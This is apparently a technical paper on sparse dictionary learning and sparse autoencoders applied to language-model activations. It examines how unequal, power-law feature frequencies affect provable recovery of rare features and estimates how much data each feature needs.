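# Rare features and unequal feature frequencies in provable dictionary recovery

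## Sparse dictionaries, activation frequencies and the uniform-usage assumption

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of statistical methods that model each data vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger set, and estimate those directions from the vectors alone. Each direction is called an atom, and the full set is called the dictionary. Engineers have long used dictionary learning on images and sound. Since about 2023 it has also been a common way to study the internals of large language models, where researchers hope that the atoms correspond to recognisable properties of text.

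Several dictionary-learning algorithms provably find the true atoms, given enough data. Most of the proofs assume that every atom occurs about equally often. This assumption does not appear to hold in language models, where measured frequencies differ by many orders of magnitude.

### The generative model

Write y for one data vector, a list of d numbers. The model is

y = Φx,

where Φ (phi) is the dictionary, a table of numbers with d rows and K columns, and x is a list of K coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Each column φ_i of Φ is one atom, scaled to length 1. Without the scaling one could double an atom, halve its coefficient and get the same data. The support of a sample is the set of atoms that have a nonzero coefficient in it, and S stands for the number of atoms in the support. Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*,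 work with exactly this model and a collection of N samples. Whoever runs the algorithm sees the samples and knows neither the dictionary nor the coefficients.

In a language model the data vectors come from the network's intermediate calculations. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token position. That list is an activation vector, and one token position gives one sample. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, put its usual length between about 1,000 and 4,000 numbers. They illustrate the model with a sentence about a muddy footprint and a broken window, from which a language model has to predict the word "burglary". Shortly before the missing word, the activation vector would be roughly

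y = h₁ · (muddy footprint) + h₂ · (broken window) + …

with h₁ and h₂ as the coefficients. The property of the text, that it mentions a muddy footprint, is a feature. The direction that represents this property inside the network is an atom.

It is an open question whether language models work this way. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took no position on whether features are real components of a model or a convenient description after the fact. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, postulate that true atoms exist and derive consequences from that. Recovery requires something to recover, so we assume from here on that true atoms exist.

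### Many atoms in few dimensions

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the data have dimensions, K > d. The same vector then has many decompositions. For example, with the two-dimensional atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) equals 3 times the first atom plus 4 times the second, and it also equals 5 times the third. The second decomposition is sparser because it uses one atom instead of two. The approach depends on choosing the sparsest decomposition, which works only if the atoms are different enough from one another.

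Coherence is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. It is 0 if all atoms are at right angles and close to 1 if some pair is nearly identical. The small example has a very high coherence of 0.8, but high-dimensional spaces can hold many more atoms at low coherence. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, call a dictionary incoherent if no two atoms have a similarity above μ/√d, where μ grows no faster than the logarithm of d. They note that randomly chosen atoms meet this condition with high probability even when K is a large power of d. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, placed 16,384 nearly random atoms in 768 dimensions, and the average atom had a similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.

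Even perfect data determine the dictionary only up to the order and signs of its atoms. Shuffling the columns of Φ and the entries of x in the same way leaves the data unchanged, as does reversing both an atom and the sign of its coefficient. K atoms therefore allow 2^K equally good choices of sign. This is why Arora and colleagues define success up to order and sign. Requiring all coefficients to be zero or positive removes the sign ambiguity, because a reversed atom would need a negative coefficient. Most networks that fit dictionaries to language models impose this restriction. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, as a result, the learned dictionaries often contain pairs of almost opposite directions, which are nearly as coherent as two directions can be.

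An atom counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction, up to sign, exceeds a stated threshold. Theorems usually give the distance between the two unit vectors instead. The squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of about 0.63.

### Sparse autoencoders

For language models the practical method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a neural network with one hidden layer. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds an offset and sets most of the results to zero. Each result is the activation of one hidden unit, called a latent. The decoder has a direction for each latent, multiplies it by the latent's activation and sums the products. These directions are the learned dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that the sum is close to the original vector while few latents are active; a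 TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each sample. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" to distinguish these learned directions from the features that researchers hypothesise. A latent may match no true feature. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors of 512 numbers each. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* have between about 16,000 and a million latents. In *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), the SAEs for a 27-billion-parameter model take vectors of 5,120 numbers and have about 80,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active per token.

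### Reconstruction and recovery

An SAE's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of the input but does not measure whether the learned directions are the true ones. Accurate reconstruction is an especially poor guide to whether the SAE has recovered rare atoms.

Suppose that an average sample has ten active atoms, that every nonzero coefficient equals 1 and that the atoms are nearly orthogonal. The average squared length of a sample is then about 10. If a learned dictionary is perfect except that it lacks one atom, which is active once in a million samples, its reconstruction has a squared error of 1 on that sample and is exact on the rest. The average squared error is 0.000001, or about one ten-millionth of the average squared length. Leaving out a thousand such atoms would raise this to about one part in ten thousand. That would still be too small to notice on a training curve,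 even though someone who wanted to study one of those features could not find it in the dictionary.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed that reconstruction quality and atom recovery can differ widely. They made artificial data from 3,200 known atoms in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When all atoms were equally frequent, a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents across a batch rather than for each sample, reached an explained variance (the share of the data's variation that the output reproduces) of about 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 atoms at a cosine threshold of 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the atoms from the same data.

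They then let the frequencies range from about one in 300,000 to about 6 in 100. All four SAE types now had an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43 percent of the atoms and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent, almost all of them among the more frequent atoms. This is a hard test, since 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions inevitably include pairs with a cosine of around 0.5. Rarity also does not explain every failure, because BatchTopK failed when all atoms were equally frequent and none were rare.

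A method that reconstructs the data better can recover the true atoms less accurately. In the experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Matryoshka SAEs, whose training also requires the first few latents to reconstruct the data on their own, came closest to the true atoms despite poor explained variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs improved their reconstruction without learning the true atoms.

### Equal and unequal activation frequencies

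The activation frequency of atom i, written π_i, is the probability that the atom is in the support of a random sample. In a language model, it is the share of token positions at which the atom is active. The frequencies of all K atoms add up to S, the average number of active atoms per sample. Under uniform usage, every atom has the same frequency, S/K.

The main alternative to uniform usage is a power law, in which the i-th most frequent atom has frequency c·i^(-α). The exponent α controls how steeply the frequencies fall, and the constant c scales them to the required total. Setting α = 0 gives uniform usage. When α is near 1, the distribution is called Zipfian, after George Zipf's rule for word frequencies.

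A dictionary of ten atoms with two active on average is enough to see the difference. Uniform usage gives each atom a frequency of 2/10. With α = 1 the constant c is about 0.68. The expected number of occurrences in 1,000 samples is then:

| Rank of atom | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform usage | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
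| Power law, α = 1 | 683 | 341 | 228 | 171 | 137 | 114 | 98 | 85 | 76 | 68 |

Both rows describe the same number of atoms and the same average sparsity. In the lower row, the tenth atom appears in a third as many samples as it would under uniform usage. If atoms switch on independently, about 46 of its 68 samples also contain the common first atom, so an algorithm has to separate the two directions using the 22 or so that remain. Peng and colleagues include a condition of this kind in their theory, requiring a fixed minimum probability that any atom j is absent when another atom i is present.

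Ten atoms are too few to show what happens at the scale of a language model. A larger example, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, is a dictionary of 100 million atoms with 10 active per token on average and α = 1, so that π_i is about 0.53/i. If usage were uniform, each atom would be active on average once in 10 million tokens, but under the power law the first atom is active at more than half of all tokens and the last about once in 190 million.

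The one-in-a-million atom from the earlier calculation sits near rank 530,000 in this dictionary, and 99.5 percent of the atoms are rarer still. Together, these rarer atoms make up nearly 3 of the 10 that are active at an average token, so leaving out all of them would visibly increase the reconstruction error, even though leaving out any one would not. With equal coefficients and nearly perpendicular atoms, an SAE that had learned only the top 530,000 atoms, half a percent of the dictionary, would still account for some 72 percent of the average squared length of the data.

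Atoms can be recovered even when their frequencies have a long tail. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated data from dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 known atoms, with frequencies that followed a power law with exponents from 0 to 1. Existing SAEs generally recovered the atoms well when the dictionary was small and the frequencies were fairly even, but did sharply worse as the dictionary grew and the tail lengthened. When the researchers replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation of the coefficients for each sample, recovery was nearly perfect in all 16 settings, so the SAEs caused part of the failure. But the experiment used a million samples with about 60 active atoms each, and under the power law even the rarest atom would have appeared several hundred times. The results therefore don't show that atoms occurring only twice in a dataset can be recovered.

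### What a recovery guarantee contains

A recovery guarantee is a theorem that specifies a model of the data, an algorithm, a number of samples, an accuracy and a probability of failure. The main theorem of Arora and colleagues is a good example.

Their data model is an incoherent dictionary with random sparse coefficients. The number S of active atoms may be at most a constant times the smaller of K^(2/5) and √d/(μ log d). Nonzero coefficients have mean zero and a minimum magnitude, and are independent given the support. No three atoms may occur together much more often than they would by chance. Each atom is active with probability of order S/K. The constant may differ between atoms, so one atom can be two or five times as frequent as another, but this ratio must stay bounded as the dictionary grows.

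The algorithm compares samples in pairs. If two samples share no atom, incoherence keeps their inner product small, so a large inner product is evidence of a shared atom. From these comparisons the algorithm assembles, for each atom, the group of samples that contain it. It estimates the atom from its group and then refines the estimate. The number of samples has to be at least of the order of

(K²/S²)·log K + K·S²·log K + K·log K·log(1/ε).

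Here ε is the accuracy, meaning that every learned atom is within distance ε of its true counterpart after reordering and sign changes. The probability of failure is at most an inverse power of d.

Under uniform usage, the ratio K/S in this theorem's sample size is the average number of samples one must draw to see a given atom once. When frequencies differ, that average varies from atom to atom. The theorem's accuracy guarantee also covers every atom at once, so a single atom that is far too rare puts the dataset outside the theorem's scope. The theorem then guarantees nothing about the frequent atoms either, even though they may be no harder to find.

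*Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) studies the easier problem of finding the coefficients when the dictionary is already known. Its discussion names as the next goal a convergence proof for atoms that are "not equally used - as seems to happen in practice". Ruetz and Schnass published such a proof three years later, and to the best of their knowledge it was the first in the theory of dictionary learning. The number of samples it requires depends on the frequency of the rarest atom.

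When some atoms are used far less than others, a recovery guarantee might still hold in full but require more data, hold only for the frequent atoms, or give no usable assurance at all. The outcome depends first on how rare the rare atoms are, and also on the dataset, the algorithm and the size of the learned dictionary.

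## Estimating how often features occur in a language model

A language model's true atoms are unknown, so researchers estimate their activation frequencies by training an SAE and counting how often each latent is active. The resulting distribution of latent frequencies matches the distribution of atom frequencies only to the extent that latents match atoms one to one.

### Counting activations and fitting a curve

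Measuring how often a latent is active requires a trained SAE and text not used to train it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside a tenth of their data, about a billion tokens, for evaluation. One runs the language model over the held-out text, passes the activation vector at each token through the SAE's encoder, and counts the tokens at which each latent is nonzero. Dividing a latent's count by the total number of tokens, N, gives its measured frequency.

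In a sample of N tokens, a latent with frequency f is active about Nf times. If its occurrences were independent, the count would vary by about the square root of Nf, so 100 occurrences would give the frequency to within about 10 percent. In 10 million tokens, a latent with a frequency of one in 100,000 is active about 100 times. One with a frequency of one in 10 million is active once on average, and has a 37 percent chance of never being active. Real counts vary more because a topic tends to recur within a document.

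The next step is to sort the latents by frequency and plot log frequency against log rank. A power law c·i^(-α) appears as a straight line with slope -α. Measured curves bend at both ends, so an exponent is hard to interpret without the range of ranks used to fit it. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, models the bend among the most frequent latents by adding an offset β to the rank, so that frequency is proportional to 1/(i + β)^α. With α = 1 and β = 6.8, the first latent is about twice as frequent as the tenth, whereas without the offset it would be ten times as frequent. The offset has little effect by rank 1,000.

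The main alternative to a power law is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the frequencies follow a bell curve. The two differ most in the tail. Under a power law with α = 1, each tenfold drop in frequency brings ten times as many atoms, until the list ends. Under a lognormal, the number of atoms peaks at some order of magnitude and falls at lower frequencies.

A straight-line fit is a poor way to tell a Zipfian distribution from a lognormal one, since any sorted list gives a falling curve. If one draws a large number of frequencies from an exact lognormal, sorts them and fits a line to the log-log plot, R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is about 0.82 however wide the lognormal is. The fitted exponent is about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, so a lognormal with a standard deviation of 1.1 would give an exponent of about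 1, as Zipf's law does. It is fairer to fit both curves over the same range and compute which of them makes the observed counts more probable.

### Measured and assumed exponents

Bricken and colleagues published their counts in 2023 as histograms of log frequency. In their one-layer language model, latents typically had frequencies between one in a thousand and one in a million. Many of the histograms had two peaks, which in one run were near one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. When the researchers increased the number of latents, they found more features, including rarer ones, which suggested to them that they had not found all the features even in this small model.

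In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 series. Over 15 million tokens, the latent frequencies were approximately lognormal, so the histogram of their logarithms had a single hump. The hump moved towards lower frequencies as the number of latents grew.

Ayonrinde analysed SAEs released by Gao and colleagues and described their latents' activation frequencies as Zipfian. The fitted curve had an R² of 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, the latents were active less often than the curve predicts. For 768-dimensional vectors, the size used in GPT-2 small, the exponent was about 1.0 and the offset about 6.8. The suggested way to estimate these values is to count activations over 100 million tokens.

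In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the second layer of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents and were trained on 50 million tokens, with activations counted over 100,000 unseen tokens. The fitted exponents were between 1.00 and 1.20, with R² between 0.868 and 0.887. Here too, the rarest latents fell well below the fitted line.

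These results agree better than the labels "lognormal" and "Zipfian" suggest. On log-log axes, a sorted lognormal is nearly straight in the middle and bends down at the end, and the data in both Zipfian fits have this shape. Peter and Søgaard's R² values are only slightly above the 0.82 that an exact lognormal would give. Ayonrinde's 0.996 is much stronger evidence for a power law, although leaving out the two ends improves the fit of either curve.

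A shortage of tokens cannot explain all of the downward bend. If the frequencies followed an exact power law with the exponents that Peter and Søgaard found, even the rarest latent would have been active about 20 to 45 times in their sample. Ayonrinde attributes the bend to training, because a latent that is rarely active receives few updates, so it becomes less useful and activates even less. The language model may also have fewer rare features than a power law implies, and the counts alone are consistent with either explanation.

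Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, found that latent frequencies were approximately Zipfian in dense retrievers, which are networks that turn queries and documents into vectors for a search engine to compare. Their SAEs had 32,768 latents with 16 active per token, and they measured the frequencies on MS MARCO, a standard search collection. The most frequent latents were active almost everywhere, and after them the curve fell less steeply than the curve for words. They gave no exponent. Dense retrievers usually start from a language model, but further training adapts them to search and they do not generate text. That training matters, since the same method scored only about half as well on search tasks when applied to BERT, an older language model without it. The retriever result is therefore only indirect evidence that generative models have a similar distribution.

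The unit of counting also affects the curve. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) reports exponents from 1.20 to 2.32 for an SAE on image data, but these come from counting the images that contain a latent, not the positions within them. In text, if occurrences were independent, a latent active at 1 percent of tokens would appear in about half of all 70-token passages, and one active at 10 percent would appear in nearly all of them. Counting passages therefore shrinks a tenfold difference between common latents to a twofold one but roughly preserves the ratios between rare latents, so an exponent from one kind of count does not apply to the other.

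Other exponents in the literature are assumptions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use Zipfian frequencies by default in their synthetic data, citing Ayonrinde and work on word frequencies, and Choi and colleagues also chose the exponents for their synthetic data. A single exponent does not fit even word frequencies. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites a study of many languages in which the distribution changes shape at a word frequency of about one in 10,000. Converted to the rank exponents used here, α is about 1.0 for words more common than that and about 1.43 for rarer words.

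### Why a latent's frequency can differ from a feature's

If the SAE has learned no latent for an atom, that atom has no point on the plot, so the count leaves out the part of the tail that the SAE missed. The part it did learn depends on the settings. In a TopK SAE with k active latents per token, the latents' frequencies add up to k, so their average is k divided by the number of latents, whatever the language model contains. Doubling the number of latents at fixed k halves the average, which accounts for some of the shift that Gao and colleagues saw.

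Peter and Søgaard raised k in proportion to the number of latents, so the average latent in all three of their SAEs is active once in 256 tokens. The agreement between the three sizes is therefore not evidence about features that occur once in a million tokens. Ayonrinde also trained SAEs in which a Zipf curve fixes in advance how many tokens each latent may be active on. Estimating the exponent from activation counts in those SAEs would be circular, because it would only recover the exponent used to train them.

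The estimated frequency also depends on the activation threshold. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of their training tokens. Of the tokens that activated the latent, 81 percent were Arabic, but this share was 25 percent among the weakest activations and 98 percent among those above 5. Counting every nonzero activation therefore includes many false positives, while a high threshold would discard some real occurrences.

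In a TopK SAE, the threshold for a latent to be active depends on how strongly the other latents activate. The two most frequent latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small track a token's position in the text, and were active at about 40 and 35 percent of tokens. They suspected that both would have been active more often without the limit on active latents.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that very frequent latents like these often reflect real structure rather than artifacts of training. When the team removed the directions that such latents span and trained new SAEs, far fewer frequent latents formed. These latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so two points at the top of the frequency plot may correspond to a single direction in the model.

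One feature can also be split over several latents that are active in different contexts. The Arabic latent was inactive on some examples of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent was active. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. If a feature that occurs at 5 percent of tokens splits evenly over 200 latents, the plot loses one point near the top and gains 200 points at 0.025 percent. Counting those points as separate features would overestimate the number of rare features.

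Larger dictionaries may make this worse. He and colleagues suspect that, at equal sparsity, their SAEs with 65,000 latents split features more than those with 16,000. They also suspect more absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some tokens, so the general latent's count falls below the frequency of its feature. They offer both conjectures to explain why the larger SAEs gave less stable results on one type of activation.

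Dead latents are not evidence of how many rare features a language model has either, because the share of latents that are dead depends heavily on the training method. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. In their experiments, up to 90 percent of latents were dead without countermeasures. With a different initialisation and an additional loss term, only 7 percent were dead even in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

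### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

Bricken and colleagues concluded that the left hump in the 2023 histograms was probably an artefact of SAE training and not a property of the language model, although it had at first looked like a large population of very rare features. They named it the ultralow density cluster. Almost none of its latents were interpretable, whereas almost all of those in the right hump were. The two groups also differed in their encoder offsets and in how closely their encoder and decoder directions agreed. Longer training eliminated more of the cluster, as one would expect if many of its latents were on their way to becoming dead.

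Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues published a summary of the results with their paper. Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half of all latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction. Since the encoder determines when a latent activates, they were in effect copies of one detector, and one input activated 95 percent of them. By contrast, two unrelated latents that are each active on one token in 100,000 would both be active on only about one token in 10 billion.

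A second SAE, trained with a different random seed, learned the same encoder direction that the cluster shared, which suggested to Nanda that the direction reflects something real in the language model. Nanda could not work out what it meant. When a new SAE was forced to avoid the direction, another cluster formed around a different one. The decoder directions were not all alike, so the learned dictionary alone would have seemed to contain many separate rare features.

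Before calling a latent a rare feature, one therefore has to check, besides its low count, whether its encoder direction is distinct, whether it activates independently of other rare latents, and whether the tokens that activate it have something in common. Finding the latent again with another random seed is not sufficient, since Nanda's cluster also reappeared. A fixed frequency cutoff doesn't work either, because the interpretable hump that Bricken and colleagues found near one in 100,000 is well below Nanda's cutoff of one in 10,000.

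Some later SAEs do not have such a cluster. Gao and colleagues looked for multiple humps and found none. However, their training method gives extra updates to latents that have not activated for 10 million tokens, so it affects the same frequency range where the cluster had appeared. A sample of 15 million tokens is also too small to measure frequencies near one in 10 million.

### Which tokens receive a latent of their own

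Token identity is a feature whose frequency one can count without an SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million latents from six language models for single-token latents, which respond mainly to one word and its variants. They found 364 in GPT-2 small, 331 of them in the first layer. The table compares the tokens that latents in that layer respond to. Its last column combines the paper's percentages with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

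| Frequency rank of token | Share of single-token latents | Share of other latents | Single-token latents per 1,000 tokens in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 5.7% | 20.4% | 19 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% | 24 |
| Above 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% | 2 |

Cho and colleagues emphasise the concentration in the middle band, but the most common tokens are almost as likely as the middle ones to have a latent of their own once we account for the number of tokens in each band. Tokens in the bottom band are about ten times less likely to have one.

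The researchers think this happens because rare tokens have to share capacity inside the language model, but an SAE that saw too few examples of each rare token would produce the same pattern. Part of the gap may also come from the definition of a single-token latent, which excludes word fragments. Without that exclusion, the number of these latents in GPT-2 small rises from 364 to 4,227, and with stricter thresholds it falls to 148. Their frequency also depends on the choice of SAE. At a comparable model size, they were 46 times as common in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs as in the Llama Scope SAEs for Meta's Llama model. The table is thus good evidence that this SAE covers rare tokens poorly, but it does not show how the language model represents them.

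### How far the measurements reach

For GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, the counts support an exponent of about 1.0 to 1.2 for the middle of the latent distribution and a steeper fall after that. Features rarer than the rarest latents of any small SAE very likely exist, because larger SAEs on the same model kept finding rarer interpretable latents. The counts do not establish how many such features there are or how their frequencies fall with rank.

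The example dictionary has 100 million atoms, far more than this evidence covers. Ayonrinde's closest fit ends at rank 20,000, where an atom in the example dictionary occurs about once in 38,000 tokens. The last atom's rank is 5,000 times higher, and it occurs once in 190 million tokens only if the exponent stays at 1.0 between those ranks. If the exponent there is 1.2, the last atom occurs about once in a billion tokens, and if it is 1.43, as for rare words, about once in 7 billion. The amount of data needed to see that atom once therefore varies by a factor of almost 40 across these exponents, and no one has measured the exponent at those ranks.

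## Calculating how much data a rare feature needs

A dataset in which an atom never occurs contains no information about that atom's direction. The atom's coefficient is zero in every sample, so replacing its column in the dictionary with any other unit vector leaves the data unchanged. No algorithm can tell which dictionary is correct, however much computation it uses. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, and in that many dimensions a randomly guessed direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the true one.

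### The chance that an atom never occurs

An atom with activation frequency π is absent from one token with probability 1 − π, and from N independent tokens with probability

(1 − π)^N ≈ e^(-Nπ).

The approximation holds when π is small. It depends only on the product Nπ, which is the expected number of occurrences. An atom with an expected count of 3 has a 5 percent chance of never occurring, and one with an expected count of 10 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

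Covering a whole dictionary takes more data than covering one atom, because some atoms will occur less often than expected by chance. If K atoms each have an expected count of λ, then on average K·e^(-λ) of them never occur. For 100 million equally frequent atoms, λ has to reach 18.4 before this average falls to one. Theorems that cover every atom at once, like that of Arora and colleagues, contain a factor of log K partly for this reason.

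### Correlation between neighbouring tokens

The formula assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that after an SAE latent activates in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, later activation vectors stay more closely aligned with the latent's direction than average. The alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in control texts made of sentences from different documents, so part of the alignment comes from the document's topic.

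Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the runs of consecutive tokens over which latents stay active in five language models. The runs mostly grew longer in deeper layers. Frequent latents have longer runs by chance, so they shuffled the tokens within each sequence, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order. After shuffling, most of the growth with depth disappeared. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that such contextual structure conflicts with assumptions in the SAE training objective.

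Runs reduce the effective number of tokens, which makes an atom more likely to be absent from the data. If an atom occurs in runs of L tokens, N tokens contain about Nπ/L separate runs, and the chance of absence is closer to e^(-Nπ/L). With an expected count Nπ of 3 and runs of five tokens, this chance rises from 5 percent to 55 percent.

Occurrences of an atom close together in a text add less information than independent ones, because neighbouring tokens share many of their other active atoms. Ten occurrences in one paragraph therefore show the atom against nearly the same background ten times. If occurrences come in groups of n, and the backgrounds within a group have correlation ρ, then m occurrences are equivalent to only m/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, with groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, recovery would need 3.7 times as many occurrences as it would if they were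 independent.

Keeping a small random share of the tokens from a much larger corpus gives the SAE training tokens that are nearly independent, though the language model has to process all of the text. Shuffling the training tokens does not help, since they still come from the same documents.

### How many occurrences determine a direction

When an atom occurs, the other atoms active in the same samples obscure it. A simple calculation roughly estimates how many occurrences are needed to average out their contributions.

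Suppose that an oracle marks the m samples that contain the atom φ, and that φ has coefficient 1 in each. Each marked sample is then φ plus a leftover, which is the sum of the other active atoms' contributions. Let r be the average squared length of the leftover. Since φ has length 1, r is also the ratio of the leftover's average energy to the atom's energy. Assume also that the leftovers are independent and have mean zero, if necessary after subtracting the dataset's mean.

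The estimate is the average of the m marked samples. It contains φ in full, while the squared length of the averaged leftover is only about r/m. In many dimensions this remainder is nearly perpendicular to φ, so the estimate is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides 1 and √(r/m). Its cosine similarity with the true atom is therefore about

1/√(1 + r/m).

Reaching a target cosine s takes m = r·s²/(1 − s²) occurrences. If ten atoms of equal strength are active in each sample and are nearly orthogonal, r = 9. A single occurrence gives a cosine of 0.32. A cosine of 0.8 needs 16 occurrences, 0.9 needs about 39, and 0.99 needs about 443. The requirement grows in proportion to r, so with 80 active atoms (r = 79), a cosine of 0.9 would need about 337 occurrences.

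Real data can fail the assumption that the leftover averages out. Suppose a second, perpendicular atom of equal strength occurs in half of the marked samples but almost nowhere else. The average then converges to φ plus half of the second atom, and its cosine with φ levels off at about 0.89, however many occurrences there are. An algorithm can still separate the two atoms by comparing marked samples with and without the second one, but the smaller group then limits the accuracy. Many theorems also assume coefficients of random sign, which cancel in the average unless the oracle gives the sign of each one too.

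Assuming an oracle is generous, because a real algorithm has to discover which samples contain the atom, and to do that it needs a rough estimate of the atom's direction. Even when an atom does occur in the data, minimax lower bounds limit how well any algorithm can recover it, and convergence theorems usually require many more samples than this calculation does.

### When one occurrence is enough

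Averaging uses more samples than necessary if we already know the rest of the dictionary. Suppose we know every other atom exactly, along with its coefficient in one noiseless sample containing φ. Subtracting the known contributions leaves a multiple of φ, and scaling it to length 1 gives the atom. In the formula, r is then zero, so m = 1 gives a cosine of 1.

Knowing which nine other atoms are active, but not their coefficients, is almost as good. One fits the nine atoms to the sample and keeps the residual. The fit also removes the part of φ in their span, but for random directions in 2,304 dimensions that is only about 0.4 percent of φ's energy.

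No one has a dictionary of this quality for a language model. Whatever the learned dictionary fails to reconstruct stays in r, and a 10 percent error on ten units of energy leaves a background as strong as the rare atom. The errors also tend not to average out, because a slightly wrong representation of a common atom produces the same error every time that atom is active. An SAE can also use its existing latents to reconstruct part of the rare atom, which removes some of the signal along with the background.

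r can be large even when explained variance is high. Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in some language models, a few extremely large activations put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can then explain 99.96 percent of the total variance and still leave 33 percent of what lies outside that direction unexplained. A rare atom most likely lies outside that direction, so the 33 percent determines how many occurrences one needs.

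### Counting occurrences in the example dictionary

The illustrative frequencies in the example dictionary add up to S = 10, so the constant c in π_i = c/i is 10 divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. With K = 100 million, that sum is about ln K + 0.58, or 19.0, which gives c ≈ 0.53.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own dictionaries, trained on 50 million tokens, with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, the larger of which was trained on 8 billion.

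The atom of rank i has an expected count of cN/i, so atoms up to rank cN/m have an expected count of at least m. Under the oracle calculation, m = 100 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.96. With 50 million tokens, atoms up to a rank of about 263,000 reach this expected count. They are 0.26 percent of the dictionary but account for about 69 percent of all activations. With 8 billion tokens, the figures are about 42 percent of the atoms and 95 percent of the activations.

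| Expected occurrences required (oracle cosine) | 50 million tokens | 500 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 (0.90) | 675,000 atoms (0.67%) | 6.7 million (6.7%) | all 100 million |
| 100 (0.96) | 263,000 (0.26%) | 2.6 million (2.6%) | 42 million (42%) |
| 443 (0.99) | 59,000 (0.06%) | 594,000 (0.59%) | 9.5 million (9.5%) |

With 8 billion tokens, the rarest atom has an expected count of 42. That is enough for the whole dictionary to pass at a cosine threshold of 0.9, but less than a tenth of it passes at 0.99. In 50 million tokens, about half of the atoms never occur.

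The number of atoms above a threshold grows in proportion to the data, but their share of all activations grows only with the logarithm of the data, by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. This is one reason measures of average performance can level off while most of the dictionary's atoms are still below the threshold.

The number of latents sets a separate limit. The widest SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues evaluated have 524,288 latents. That is about twice the number of atoms that occur at least 100 times in 50 million tokens, but little more than 1 percent of the number that do so in 8 billion. If the example dictionary were real, an SAE of that width would have too little data at 50 million tokens and too few latents at 8 billion.

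If all atoms were used equally often, each would have an expected count of 5 in 50 million tokens, so nearly all would occur but hardly any often enough to recover. With 8 billion tokens, each would occur about 800 times, and the oracle could recover every one to a cosine above 0.99. Under the power law, frequent atoms become recoverable with much less data than under uniform usage, while rare ones need much more.

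### How the exponent changes the result

For a general power law π_i = c·i^(-α), requiring Nπ_i ≥ m and solving for the rank gives

i ≤ (cN/m)^(1/α).

Doubling the data doubles the number of atoms above the threshold when α = 1, but multiplies that number by only 1.59 when α = 1.5.

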